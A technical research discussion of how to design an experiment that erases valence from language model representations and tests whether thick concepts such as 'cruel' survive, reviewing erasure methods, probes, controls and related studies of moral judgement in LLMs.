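**Word norms** are average ratings of single words. The usual English list covers 13,915 words, and according to *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, its highest-rated words include "vacation" (8.53 out of 9), "happiness" (8.48) and "Christmas" (8.37). These words name pleasant things, but being pleasant is different from deserving praise. Averaging the norms over a sentence could even give the sentence about the cruel medic a better score than the one about the medic who removes the bullet.

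An eraser trained on norms like these can also pick up prejudice. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, trained a classifier to find the direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words, then used it to score sentences about people. In the model GPT-Neo, over 90% of the sentences in the most pleasant tenth contained "heterosexual", and over 99% of those in the least pleasant tenth contained "homosexual". Deleting that direction would alter information about who was involved in an act as well as whether the act was good.

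*Thickness is more than affective valence* compared thick and descriptive words and showed that even accurate word norms leave out part of what makes a word thick. Matteo Colombo and Giovanni Cassani had already argued in a 2024 talk that thick terms can't be reduced to valence norms, according to the abstract on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Thick Terms* page. The comparison also found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms, which is hard to reconcile with Willemsen and Reuter's result.

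*An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that valence reliably predicted people's responses in two tasks involving thick words, as did the words they appear near in large collections of text. An eraser fitted to word norms would therefore probably remove some of the relevant information and leave some behind. But this evidence comes from tests of words, while the experiment uses descriptions of acts that leave the thick word out. The evidence also doesn't establish that the remaining difference is evaluative.

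**Sentiment labels** usually record whether a writer expresses a positive or negative opinion, as in a film review. Reviews are full of the evaluative words that the descriptions must avoid. An eraser trained on reviews might remove the information that a writer is complaining but keep the information that a medic did something terrible.

**Approval ratings** come closest to what the philosophers are arguing about. Researchers would ask people how much they approve or disapprove of what the person did. *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* has separate ratings for approval and pleasantness, but only of single words. For the experiment, people would have to rate the acts themselves.

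**Moral verdicts** cover only some evaluations. Risking one's life for an umbrella is stupid, but most people wouldn't call it immoral. An eraser fitted to labels of right and wrong could therefore fail to remove the evaluation that distinguishes courage from rashness. The same labels would work better for *cruel*, since cruel acts are nearly always wrong.

Approval is the best main label for both concepts, with moral verdicts and pleasantness as checks. To test Elstein and Hurka's theory, researchers would also need ratings of the goals and harms, such as how good it is to save a baby or an umbrella.

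Experimenters also have to choose whether to label valence with classes, such as good and bad, or with numbers. Liga and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version of a pair was better, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.977 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When they rated how much worse the other version was, α was only 0.335. A good-or-bad label is therefore much more reliable than a single person's numerical rating. By the standard formula for averaging raters, raising the reliability from 0.335 to 0.9 would take roughly 20 people per act.

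### Choosing the texts that fit the eraser

Researchers could fit the eraser on acts like those in the test, or on unrelated texts about good and bad events. An eraser fitted on similar acts can remove information about suffering as well as valence. Fitting it on unrelated texts avoids this problem but may leave some valence in the representations of the test acts.

The two-number example from the previous section shows the difference. There, h records whether someone knowingly inflicted suffering and v is valence. Suppose researchers fit mean projection on everyday events that involve no such suffering, such as sunny days and flat tyres. The good and bad means then differ by (0, 2), so the eraser deletes only v. When applied to the cruel, rude and kind acts, it leaves h intact, as an ideal eraser would. But h still predicts the valence of these acts 75% of the time, so a fresh valence probe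 would seem to show leakage even though v is completely gone.

A direction that separates good from bad in one set of texts may work poorly in another. Liga and colleagues took a direction for moral judgement from their original pairs and applied it unchanged to everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. It separated acceptable from unacceptable scenarios with an AUC of only 0.67 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller model's own answers barely separated them either, so the direction may not be the only reason for its low score.

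As a compromise, researchers could fit the eraser on separate descriptions written in the same style. These would include no cruel acts, and the good acts would involve as much suffering as the bad ones. The good acts would include a nurse setting a broken bone, and the bad ones a driver hitting a cyclist while texting. Researchers could then repeat the test with an eraser fitted on a sample that includes cruel acts. If *cruel* survived one eraser and not the other, the result would depend on the fitting texts.

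### Three tests of survival

After erasure, researchers can test a classifier that they trained beforehand and left frozen, train a new one, or ask the model itself.

**A frozen classifier** shows whether the original way of recognising cruelty depended on the deleted direction, but its failure does not show that the information is gone. In the sample with equal numbers of cruel, rude, kind and justified-harm acts, the score h − v is 2 for cruel acts and at most 1 for the rest, so a cut-off of 1.5 identifies cruelty perfectly. After LEACE sets v to zero, no act scores above 1, so the frozen classifier misses every cruel act. A new classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 catches every cruel act, but it also catches the justified harms.

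*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an even simpler case. Suppose a vector contains the same fact twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second number without loss. Jiang found the same pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. When Jiang removed one probe direction and trained a new probe, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

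A retrained classifier is the right main test for the philosophical dispute, because it shows whether someone could learn to pick out cruel acts from what is left after erasure. Different kinds of classifier can give different answers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tried to recover erased gender from biographies with several kinds, each trained from scratch. A support vector machine reached 54.3% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 56.8%, where guessing would give 53.7%. Researchers should choose their classifiers in advance, since trying many and reporting the best would make it too easy to find that the extension survived.

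A powerful classifier might also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe that does well on this task can succeed by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

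selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For descriptions of acts, we could check whether a probe can recognise scenarios by giving each scenario an arbitrary label that all its paraphrases share. If the probe can learn those labels, a test on new paraphrases of old scenarios would prove little, because the probe could pass by recognising the scenario. The safest remedy is to keep whole scenarios out of training, so that a probe tested on a scenario about a burning house, for example, was not trained on any version of it.

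To test whether a model uses the deleted information, researchers edit the vectors, let the model continue, and ask it about the act. The question should require a description of the act, as "Was this cruel or dishonest?" does. Knowing only whether the act was good or bad is enough to answer "Was this cruel or kind?"

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of test for grammar in BERT. A probe could detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information slightly improved the model's word predictions. In one of Jiang's runs, a new probe scored 0.514 after erasure, where chance was 0.5, but the model still solved the task as well as before.

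Elazar and colleagues also measured how well later layers rebuild what an eraser deletes. When they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, which is the reason to erase at every layer.

### Controls

#### Random directions

Elazar and colleagues' main control, removing an equal number of random directions, can be unstable. In their experiment on detailed part-of-speech tags, BERT's accuracy was 12.31% after INLP and 56.47% after random removal, which suggested that the model relied on the tags. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, they needed 765 directions instead of 585, and random removal did more damage than INLP.

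One set of random directions isn't enough either. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results varied so much between sets that a researcher could wrongly dismiss a feature as irrelevant by chance. Using many sets and reporting the spread addresses this problem.

With LEACE, the control is too easy to pass. Removing one random direction out of 2,048 will usually do almost nothing, so almost any erasure would look special by comparison. Jiang's stricter control uses random directions along which the vectors vary about as much as they do along the deleted one.

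#### An unrelated property and a matched descriptive concept

Erasing an irrelevant property, such as whether an act happened indoors, tests whether any edit based on labels would damage *cruel*. The property should be about as easy to predict as valence, and about as common among cruel acts as among others.

Researchers could use a matched descriptive concept to test whether erasing valence damages concepts that involve no evaluation. "Planned in advance" might work because it is descriptive and, like cruelty, can take many forms, so it shouldn't be trivially easy to detect with a probe. They would build a second sample with the same proportions as the first, so that every planned act is bad and the share of bad acts that are planned matches the share that are cruel in the first sample. They would also choose items so that a probe does equally well on both concepts before erasure. Any loss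 in performance that comes only from the overlap with valence should then affect both concepts. If performance fell much more for *cruel*, the overlap could not explain the difference.

#### Bad acts alone, and pairs without cruelty

Testing the probe only on bad acts stops it from using the difference between good and bad, but cruel acts may still be worse than the others. The comparison should therefore include thefts, frauds and betrayals that people condemn as strongly as the cruel acts.

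Boundary pairs are a harder test, but a probe that has found leftover valence would get every pair right, because the cruel act in each pair is also the bad one. Researchers can check for this with pairs in which neither act is cruel, such as picking up a lost wallet to return it or to empty it. If the probe usually gives the theft the higher cruelty score, it is treating badness as a sign of cruelty. A usually lower score for the theft is less concerning, because the balance rule implies that a linear probe that still detects cruelty after LEACE should score good acts above bad acts that are not cruel, on average.

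#### Giving the label back

Elazar and colleagues also put the erased labels back into the vectors and retrained the final layers. BERT's accuracy recovered fully for coarse part-of-speech tags, but for grammatical relations it reached only 73.78%, compared with 94.12% originally, so INLP had also destroyed information other than the labels.

For *cruel*, researchers would attach the good-or-bad label to each edited vector and retrain the probe. They should compare it with a probe trained on the original vectors with the same label attached, since an extra label can help even when nothing is missing. In the earlier INLP example, where every act ended up at (0, 0), the label would separate cruel acts from kind ones but not from rude ones, which would show that the edit had removed more than valence.

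Some damage is likely with any method. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) tested leading methods and found that all of them traded completeness, how fully they changed the target property, against selectivity, how well they left other properties alone. (Selectivity here is different from Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

### Setting the pass mark in advance

A convenient measure of survival is the share of a probe's advantage over guessing that remains:

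R = (AUC after erasure − 0.5) / (AUC before erasure − 0.5).

If the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.82, for example, R is 0.8. Researchers should calculate R separately for bad acts alone and for boundary pairs, because a probe might pass one test and fail the other. For boundary pairs, the share in which the cruel act scores higher can replace AUC, since guessing also gives 0.5.

The pass mark should depend on how much the matched descriptive concept loses. Before running their models, Liga and colleagues decided to treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference, a common convention for judging two averages equivalent. They required the whole confidence interval to fall inside that range. This requirement matters because a small study can easily fail to find a significant difference when a large one exists. The following rules apply the same idea to erasure, although the exact numbers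 are a matter of judgement.

| Verdict | Rule for each comparison |
|---|---|
| No verdict | The probe's score for *cruel* was below 0.8 before erasure, new linear probes can still predict valence on held-out acts (AUC above 0.55), or a control erasure does similar damage to *cruel* |
| Survival | R for *cruel* is at least 0.8 times R for the descriptive concept, across the whole confidence interval |
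| Collapse | R for *cruel* is below 0.2 across the whole interval, while R for the descriptive concept is above 0.5 |
| Partial loss | Anything else |

Even a result that meets the rule for survival should not count if the probe also picks out the bad act in pairs without cruelty.

These rules require a large sample. With 100 boundary pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a probe with chance accuracy would run from about 40% to 60%. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points either side of 50% takes about 400 pairs, five times the 80 moral pairs that Liga and colleagues kept.

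The choice of layer also needs a rule. In one of Jiang's tasks, probes were perfect at several consecutive layers, so which one counted as "best" was a matter of chance. Deleting the probe's direction reduced one small model's above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the next. Jiang solved this by choosing the earliest layer at which the probe comes within half a percentage point of its maximum accuracy. A thick-concept experiment could use the same rule for the *cruel* probe before any erasure.

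## How much valence remains after erasure

Unless erasure has removed all valence from the vectors, a probe that still works for *cruel* is not evidence that the concept keeps its extension without valence. Valence can remain in forms that a linear probe does not detect.

### Patterns that a linear probe misses

In the word-vector test in *Null It Out*, a linear classifier could only guess at gender after INLP was applied. But when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same edited vectors, it still got 85.0% right. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg had already shown in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that deleting a hand-picked gender direction hides the bias in word vectors but leaves the information in place.

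Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeated the test with a support vector machine that can learn curved boundaries. They also tried kernelised concept erasure and their own method, IGBP, both designed for nonlinear classifiers. IGBP works like INLP but uses neural networks. It moves each vector to the current network's decision boundary, then trains a new network and repeats.

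| Eraser | Accuracy on gender, linear probe (%) | Accuracy on gender, curved boundaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| INLP | 55.0 | 94.4 |
| Kernelised concept erasure | 60.0 | 96.2 |
| IGBP | 56.6 | 69.9 |

The linear probe makes all three erasers look fairly successful, but the other probe shows that two of them removed very little.

Valence can remain after erasure makes the group means equal, because the groups can still differ in spread. If the good acts all lie near zero along some direction and the bad acts lie near −2 and +2, the distance from zero reveals the valence. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much differences in spread matter. They erased sycophancy, gender or safety from the vectors of 13 language models, which gave 39 settings. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the erased concept better than guessing, by an average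 of 18.6 percentage points. Deleting the two directions in which the groups' spread differed most reduced this to 8.9 points. How much remains also depends on the concept, since linear methods were already enough for sycophancy.

If researchers test for valence with a linear probe and for cruelty with a neural network, the cruelty probe may be using valence that the linear probe could not detect. The valence probe therefore has to be at least as powerful as the cruelty probe.

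### Recovering valence from a classifier's answers

A classifier's answers can also reveal an erased label. But *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that a yes-or-no classifier that computes linear scores and converts them into probabilities cannot leak a two-class label that the vectors guard. If the answers to "Is this cruel?" revealed valence, we could read "yes" as "bad" and "no" as "good" and would have a linear classifier for valence, which guardedness rules out.

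The proof uses a stricter kind of guardedness than LEACE provides. It allows classifiers to output only two probability values, which amounts to scoring them by accuracy. LEACE gives good and bad acts equal means, but a cut-off can still be accurate when the means are equal. In the earlier sample of cruel, rude and kind acts, the cut-off that identified cruelty after LEACE also predicted valence correctly 75% of the time. The stricter condition is very demanding, because if good and bad acts are equally common and no cut-off in any direction beats guessing, the two groups have identical distributions (by the Cramér–Wold theorem) and no classifier can recover any information about valence.

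With more than two answers, the leak can be total. Suppose each vector has two numbers after erasure. The first is 1 if the stakes are serious and −1 if they are minor. The second is 1 if the act is aimed at somebody's feelings and −1 otherwise.

| Kind of act | Stakes | Aimed at feelings | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 1 | 1 | Bad |
| Rude | −1 | −1 | Bad |
| Kind | −1 | 1 | Good |
| Brave | 1 | −1 | Good |

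If the four kinds are equally common, the good acts and the bad acts each have a mean of (0, 0), so the vectors linearly guard valence. A classifier trained to choose among the four words can use each kind's position as the weights for that word, so a cruel act scores 2 for "cruel", −2 for "rude" and 0 for the other two. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, gives "cruel" a probability of 78%, and tripling the weights raises this to over 99%. The classifier is right about every act, and anyone who sees its answers can work out the valence, because cruel and rude acts are bad and kind and brave acts are good.

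A final linear layer can recover erased information because picking the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever straight boundaries divide the vectors into regions that each contain only one value of the erased label. They point out that earlier work, including *Null It Out*, had assumed it was impossible. A language model chooses its next word with a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so erasing valence from the last layer does not guarantee that the model's answers will be free of it.

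In this example, all four concepts survive on descriptive grounds because the classifier needs only the act's stakes and target. But reporting that the classifier worked on vectors without valence would be wrong. With a real model, researchers would not know what the two numbers stood for, and could not easily tell this case from one where the classifier used leftover evaluation.

### Removing the wrong direction

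*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* removed a valence axis from Qwen3-4B. The axis came from nine short emotional stories, each with 50 paraphrases, and was the direction along which the nine stories' average vectors varied most (their first principal component). Position along this axis alone sorted film-review sentences with an AUC of 0.832, almost as well as a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples (0.837). Yet removing the axis lowered a retrained probe's AUC by only 0.002.

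That tiny drop was still 9.8 standard deviations larger than the drops from removing 20 random directions. The random-direction control shows that the axis carried sentiment, but a researcher who relied on it might wrongly conclude that deleting the axis had removed the sentiment.

Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors, whereas LEACE deletes only one direction for a two-class label. Both can be correct because many directions can predict the label even though the class means differ along only one.

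#### Errors from a limited sample

LEACE's guarantee covers only the acts used to fit it, and a simple case shows how much valence could remain in new ones. Suppose that vectors have d dimensions, that they are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction within each group, and that the true means are a distance of 2 apart. The best linear probe then has an AUC of 0.92. If researchers estimate the difference between the means from n acts, half of them good, the squared error of the estimate is about

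ε² = 4d/n.

Deleting the estimated direction leaves the true means a distance of √(4ε² / (4 + ε²)) apart. The table gives the AUC that the best possible linear probe would have on new acts.

| Acts used to fit the eraser | AUC with 2,048 dimensions | AUC with 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The first column probably overstates how much valence remains, because real vectors vary mainly along far fewer directions. A real probe would also need many examples to find the remaining difference. Even so, an eraser fitted on a few hundred acts could leave most of the valence in new acts.

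Reducing the number of dimensions first makes the estimate more reliable. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) reduced BERT's vectors from 768 numbers to 128 before erasing anything. This reduction may discard some of the information that distinguishes cruel acts. Researchers could check by comparing the *cruel* probe's performance before and after the reduction.

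### Later layers

After LEACE erases valence, a model's next layer can make it linearly detectable again. In the sample of cruel, rude and kind acts, LEACE left a score u of 3 for cruel acts, −1 for rude acts and 1 for kind acts, so the good and bad acts both averaged 1. If a unit in the next layer outputs u − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, it outputs 2 for the cruel acts and 0 for the rest. The bad acts then average 1 and the good acts 0, so a linear probe can detect valence.

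Valence can also return through attention, which can copy it from tokens with unedited vectors. These routes could explain why probes on BERT's later layers recovered most of the grammatical information that Elazar and colleagues had deleted from earlier layers. Concept scrubbing reduces the problem by erasing at every layer. The problem does not arise in the basic experiment, because the probe reads the edited vectors directly.

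### Erasers designed for nonlinear classifiers

To hide valence from every classifier, an eraser has to give the representations of good and bad acts the same distribution, not just the same mean. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to do this.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do it with a linear edit. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups as small as possible:

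MMD² = E[k(g, g′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(g, b)].

Here g and g′ are the vectors of two random good acts, b and b′ are those of two random bad acts, and k measures how close two vectors are. If the two groups have the same distribution, acts are on average as close to members of the other group as to members of their own, so the MMD is zero. When k is a Gaussian function of distance, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. Researchers choose how many dimensions LEOPARD keeps, and keeping fewer removes more of the label. LEOPARD works better after LEACE, because on its own it can leave a strong linear signal.

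Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a neural network to produce new vectors while penalising the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear features of the vector and features of the erased label. With suitable features, it is zero only if the vector and the label are independent. After each round of training, a second step keeps features that covary with the original vectors but not with the erased label, and the process repeats. On frozen BERT vectors from three datasets, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers to chance, while the best older methods left it 8 to 12 points above chance.

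The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, is an autoencoder. An encoder converts each vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the erased label c. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c),

where λ sets the importance of erasure. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z does not need to contain it, but z does need to contain everything else.

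The table compares the three methods on the biographies, using BERT vectors. Always guessing the more common gender gives about 54%.

| Method | Accuracy on gender (%) | Accuracy on profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD (150 dimensions kept) | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD (50 dimensions kept) | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
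| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the others from the autoencoder paper. The two papers used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little. The autoencoder clearly preserves the most information about professions, but it does not always remove gender completely. After it was applied to vectors from Llama-3.2-1B, probes predicted profession with about 81% accuracy but could still predict gender with about 63% accuracy.

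#### MANCE

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, assumes that the vectors of ordinary texts occupy a small, curved part of the space, and that an edit does less damage if it keeps the vector there.

1. Train a neural network to predict the label, and calculate which small change to the vector would alter the prediction most.
2. Find the nearest vectors from ordinary texts, and work out the main directions in which they vary.
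3. Keep only the part of the change that lies along those directions.
4. Move the vector by a short step, then repeat, retraining the network every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the groups' spread differs most. Avitan and colleagues compared erasers after limiting how much accuracy each could lose on another concept, such as profession when they erased gender. These are the results for the 39 settings with a limit of 3 percentage points. The last column leaves out settings where a method exceeded the limit.

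| Method | Average leakage above guessing (points) | Settings in which leakage was within half a point of zero |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

The zero for MANCE++ is probably too favourable. Avitan and colleagues chose which round to report by its leakage on the test data, and they measured leakage with a small neural network, the kind of classifier that MANCE trains against. This can miss leakage that other classifiers would find. IGBP also trained against neural networks, but a support vector machine could still recover gender with 69.9% accuracy. The figures for Obliviator are also uncertain, because according to another table in the same paper, it stayed within the limit in only 13 settings and left no leakage in them.

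Correlation between the concepts increased the loss from erasure here too. When the loss was limited to 1 point, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in only 3 of the 13 models, because gender is closely related to profession. With a limit of 5 points, it succeeded in 12. Valence and cruelty are probably more closely related than gender and profession, so erasing valence would likely cause a greater loss.

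#### Separating the concepts first

Pont and Garth tried to reduce this loss by transforming the vectors before erasure. They measured the interference between two concepts as the share of one concept's predictability that disappears when LEACE erases the other, then trained a transformation to lower it. The transformation improved all seven erasers they tested, including LEOPARD and Obliviator. With LEACE, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.5% to 81.6% for biographies and from 13.7% to 74.5% for photographs of birds.

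Those comparisons required only linear leakage to be below 10% on a scale adjusted for guessing, so they do not show that nonlinear leakage was low. The transformation also uses labels for both concepts. In the thick-concept experiment, it would be trained to separate cruelty from valence, but the experiment is supposed to test whether they can be separated.

### New features made from valence

Neural erasers create a further difficulty because their input includes valence, which they can use to compute new features. In the sample with equal numbers of cruel acts, rude acts, kind acts and justified harms, an ideal eraser would leave only h, which records whether someone knowingly inflicted suffering. A neural eraser could instead output a different number, w.

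| Kind of act | Valence | h | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Rude | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Kind | Good | 0 | 1 |
| Justified harm | Good | 1 | 0 |

Half of the good acts and half of the bad acts have w = 1, so w is independent of valence and no probe could recover valence from it. But w separates every cruel act from every justified harm, which h cannot do. A researcher who tested boundary pairs would report that *cruel* had survived intact, even though the eraser had used valence to compute w.

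Cruelty labels give no basis for an eraser to keep h rather than w, because the two predict cruelty equally well over the whole sample. The autoencoder's main theorem also allows w, since the decoder can work out h from w and the valence label and so reconstruct perfectly. The theorem on steering (changing a vector's label while keeping its other content) needs an extra assumption that rules out this kind of relabelling. That assumption holds if every value of the remaining content has a different probability, but here h = 0 and h = 1 are equally common.

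When this problem occurs, the probe mistakes kind acts for cruel ones, so researchers should check all four kinds of act after a nonlinear erasure, not just boundary pairs. LEACE cannot create a feature like w because its edit is linear. This is a good reason to keep it as the main eraser and use the neural methods as checks.

### What the methods guarantee

Zero MMD or HSIC over the whole population would protect against every classifier, which LEACE does not guarantee. But training only shrinks an estimate computed from a sample. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements with a fixed kind of probe, not as proof that nobody can recover the label.

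The strongest theorem is about the autoencoder. If reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the erased label, then z keeps all the other information in the vector. But the proof assumes that this other information is also independent of the label. That is roughly true for some concepts, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports a simulation in which small departures from independence did little harm. The assumption fails for cruelty and valence, because the facts that make an act cruel also help to predict that it is bad. The bound for complete erasure then applies, and some of the other information is unavoidably lost.

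Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that general nonlinear erasure without damage to other information is intractable. The four-way example suggests why this might be true even for unrelated concepts. There, valence depended on whether two numbers had the same sign, and could not be predicted from either number alone. In a vector of 2,048 numbers, valence could likewise depend on the signs of 20 of them and be unpredictable from any 19. An eraser would have more than 10⁴⁷ sets of 20 to consider, and if some labels were wrong, no known method would find the right set quickly. Language models probably don't store valence like this, but a fully general eraser would have to handle such cases. The good results of 2026 do not refute the conjecture, because they concern particular datasets and probes.

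### Checks before reporting that valence is gone

Since no single probe is enough, researchers should run a series of checks on the edited vectors.

1. Use separate scenarios to fit the eraser, train the valence probes and test them. Then repeat the test on acts from a different source.
2. Train several kinds of valence probe, including one that the eraser did not train against. Report the highest score, as Akbari and colleagues do, and repeat everything with shuffled labels to see how high the best of several probes can score by luck.
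3. Calculate HSIC or MMD between the edited vectors and valence, then shuffle the labels 1,000 times and recalculate. If the real value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, some valence remains.
4. Measure how hard valence is to learn as well as how accurately a probe predicts it. Saillenfest and Lemberger use minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels if they already have the vectors. The two measures can disagree. On the biographies, an older neural eraser called FaRM made gender harder to learn than LEOPARD did (237 kilobits against 194), but a probe was more accurate after FaRM (58.8% against 54.1%).
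5. Test labels that the eraser did not use. After erasing approval, for example, try to predict pleasantness, moral verdicts and how extreme the approval ratings were.
6. Repeat the probes on only the acts that are not cruel, because valence can be unpredictable over a whole sample but predictable within part of it.
7. Try to predict valence from the cruelty classifier's answers and scores, both alone and together with those for *rude*, *kind* and *brave*.
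8. If the model continues from the edited vectors, probe for valence at every later layer and token.
9. Add a weak artificial signal to the edited vectors, such as the four-way pattern above, and find out how strong it must be before the checks detect it. A real signal of the same kind could be almost as strong and go unnoticed.
10. Ask people to record descriptive facts about each act, such as whether anyone was in pain or had consented, and predict valence from these facts alone. If a probe on the edited vectors does no better, the remaining leakage may come from the descriptions. If it does much better, the vectors probably still contain evaluation, and a working probe for *cruel* could be using it.

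## Results from removing evaluative and moral information

No published study appears to have run the full experiment, in which researchers erase valence (step 3), check with a new probe how much is left (step 4) and train another probe for a thick concept (step 5). The usual tests of erasers do roughly the reverse. In one test, used in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, researchers erase the race of a tweet's author and try to keep the tweet's sentiment. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues asked for experiments on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with a check that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Several studies have edited evaluative or moral information in language models, but each covers only part of the design.

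### The verdict and the kind of standard

Someone who calls a remark rude judges it to be bad by the standard of good manners. Liga and colleagues studied how 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, handle both the judgment and the standard. They used 227 pairs, each with a better and a worse version. The two versions differ by a moral standard in some pairs, by prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of someone's reasoning in others, and only in how good a thing or situation is in the rest.

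To find the attention heads that produce the verdict, they ran a model on the worse version of a pair, such as mocking a crying child, and replaced one head's output with its output for the better version, comforting the child. They then measured how far this moved the model's answer towards words such as "good" and away from words such as "wrong". Using a separate set of pairs, they picked ten heads in each model that seemed specific to morality.

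The heads were general. On the new pairs, with "morally" in the prompt, they accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral and non-moral standards (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without that word, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90). Liga and colleagues also removed the heads by fixing their output at its average. The table shows how much of the preference for the better version disappeared in the median model.

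| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other standards | Things and situations | Ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase, then "is" | 24% | 22% | 14% | 2–3% |
| The phrase, then "is socially" | 37% | 35% | 22% | 3–4% |
| A question asking whether it is good or bad | 30% | 35% | 30% | 3–4% |
| A choice between the two versions | 24% | 21% | 13% | 5–7% |

In the last row the model answers "A" or "B", so neither the question nor the answer contains an evaluative word. The results there are less consistent. The ten heads mattered more than any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for the other standards.

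Removing these heads would be a poor way to erase valence. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing them cut the difference in average score between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%. But the AUC for telling the acts apart fell only from 0.90 to 0.86 with one prompt, and by similar amounts with two others. Because the scores still separated the acts nearly as well, an experiment that relied on this edit would fail at step 4.

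#### Naming the standard

The models also have information about which standard is at stake. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". In 81 to 92% of cases, the word for a standard to which the models gave the highest probability was the one human annotators had chosen. Guessing among the five standards would match the annotators 20% of the time.

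Topic alone doesn't explain this, because a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral case in about 90% of pairs matched for topic. In one such pair, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is mainly a moral matter, while driving off without fastening your own is mainly imprudent.

Liga and colleagues then tested whether this information affects the verdict in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They estimated the direction in which a hidden state must move to make the model more likely to produce moral words than words for the other standards. They derived this direction from the model's vocabulary, so it could not simply reflect quirks of the test pairs. They deleted it at one layer, reversed it, or swapped it for the direction of words about safety.

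Deleting or swapping the direction weakened the models' verdicts on moral pairs by 2 to 11%. In seven of the eight models, the loss was specific to moral pairs, because the preference on pairs with other standards fell by about half as much or not at all. When the prompt included "morally", the loss was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

Interfering with the kind of standard barely changes the verdict, which is some evidence that a model can represent the two separately. The thick-concept experiment depends on a similar separation, but it would delete the verdict and test whether the kind survives, whereas Liga and colleagues deleted the kind and measured the verdict. They also did not train a new probe to check whether the edit removed the information about the standard. Most of that information may have remained, which would also explain the small loss.

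They came closer to the proposed experiment when they reversed the direction of the verdict itself, which runs from words such as "wrong" to words such as "right". At three quarters of the way through the network, this reversed most or all of the preference in the Llama models and one of the Gemma models, for every kind of pair. But they measured only the verdict afterwards. The natural next step would be to delete the verdict direction and ask the models again what each phrase "is a matter of". Their pairs and code are public, so this would take little work.

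Even if the models still named the right standard, it would not follow that *rude* had survived. Greeting your host at a party and avoiding your host are both matters of manners, but only one is rude. Suppose a sample contains the five standards in equal numbers, each with as many good acts as bad ones, so that rude acts make up a tenth of it. An ideal eraser would delete the verdict and keep the standard. Rude acts would then tie with polite ones and rank above the other eight groups, for an AUC of

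(8 + 1/2) / 9 = 0.94.

The probe would seem to work very well, but it would do no better than chance at distinguishing rude acts from polite ones. The same would happen with *just* on Elstein and Hurka's analysis.

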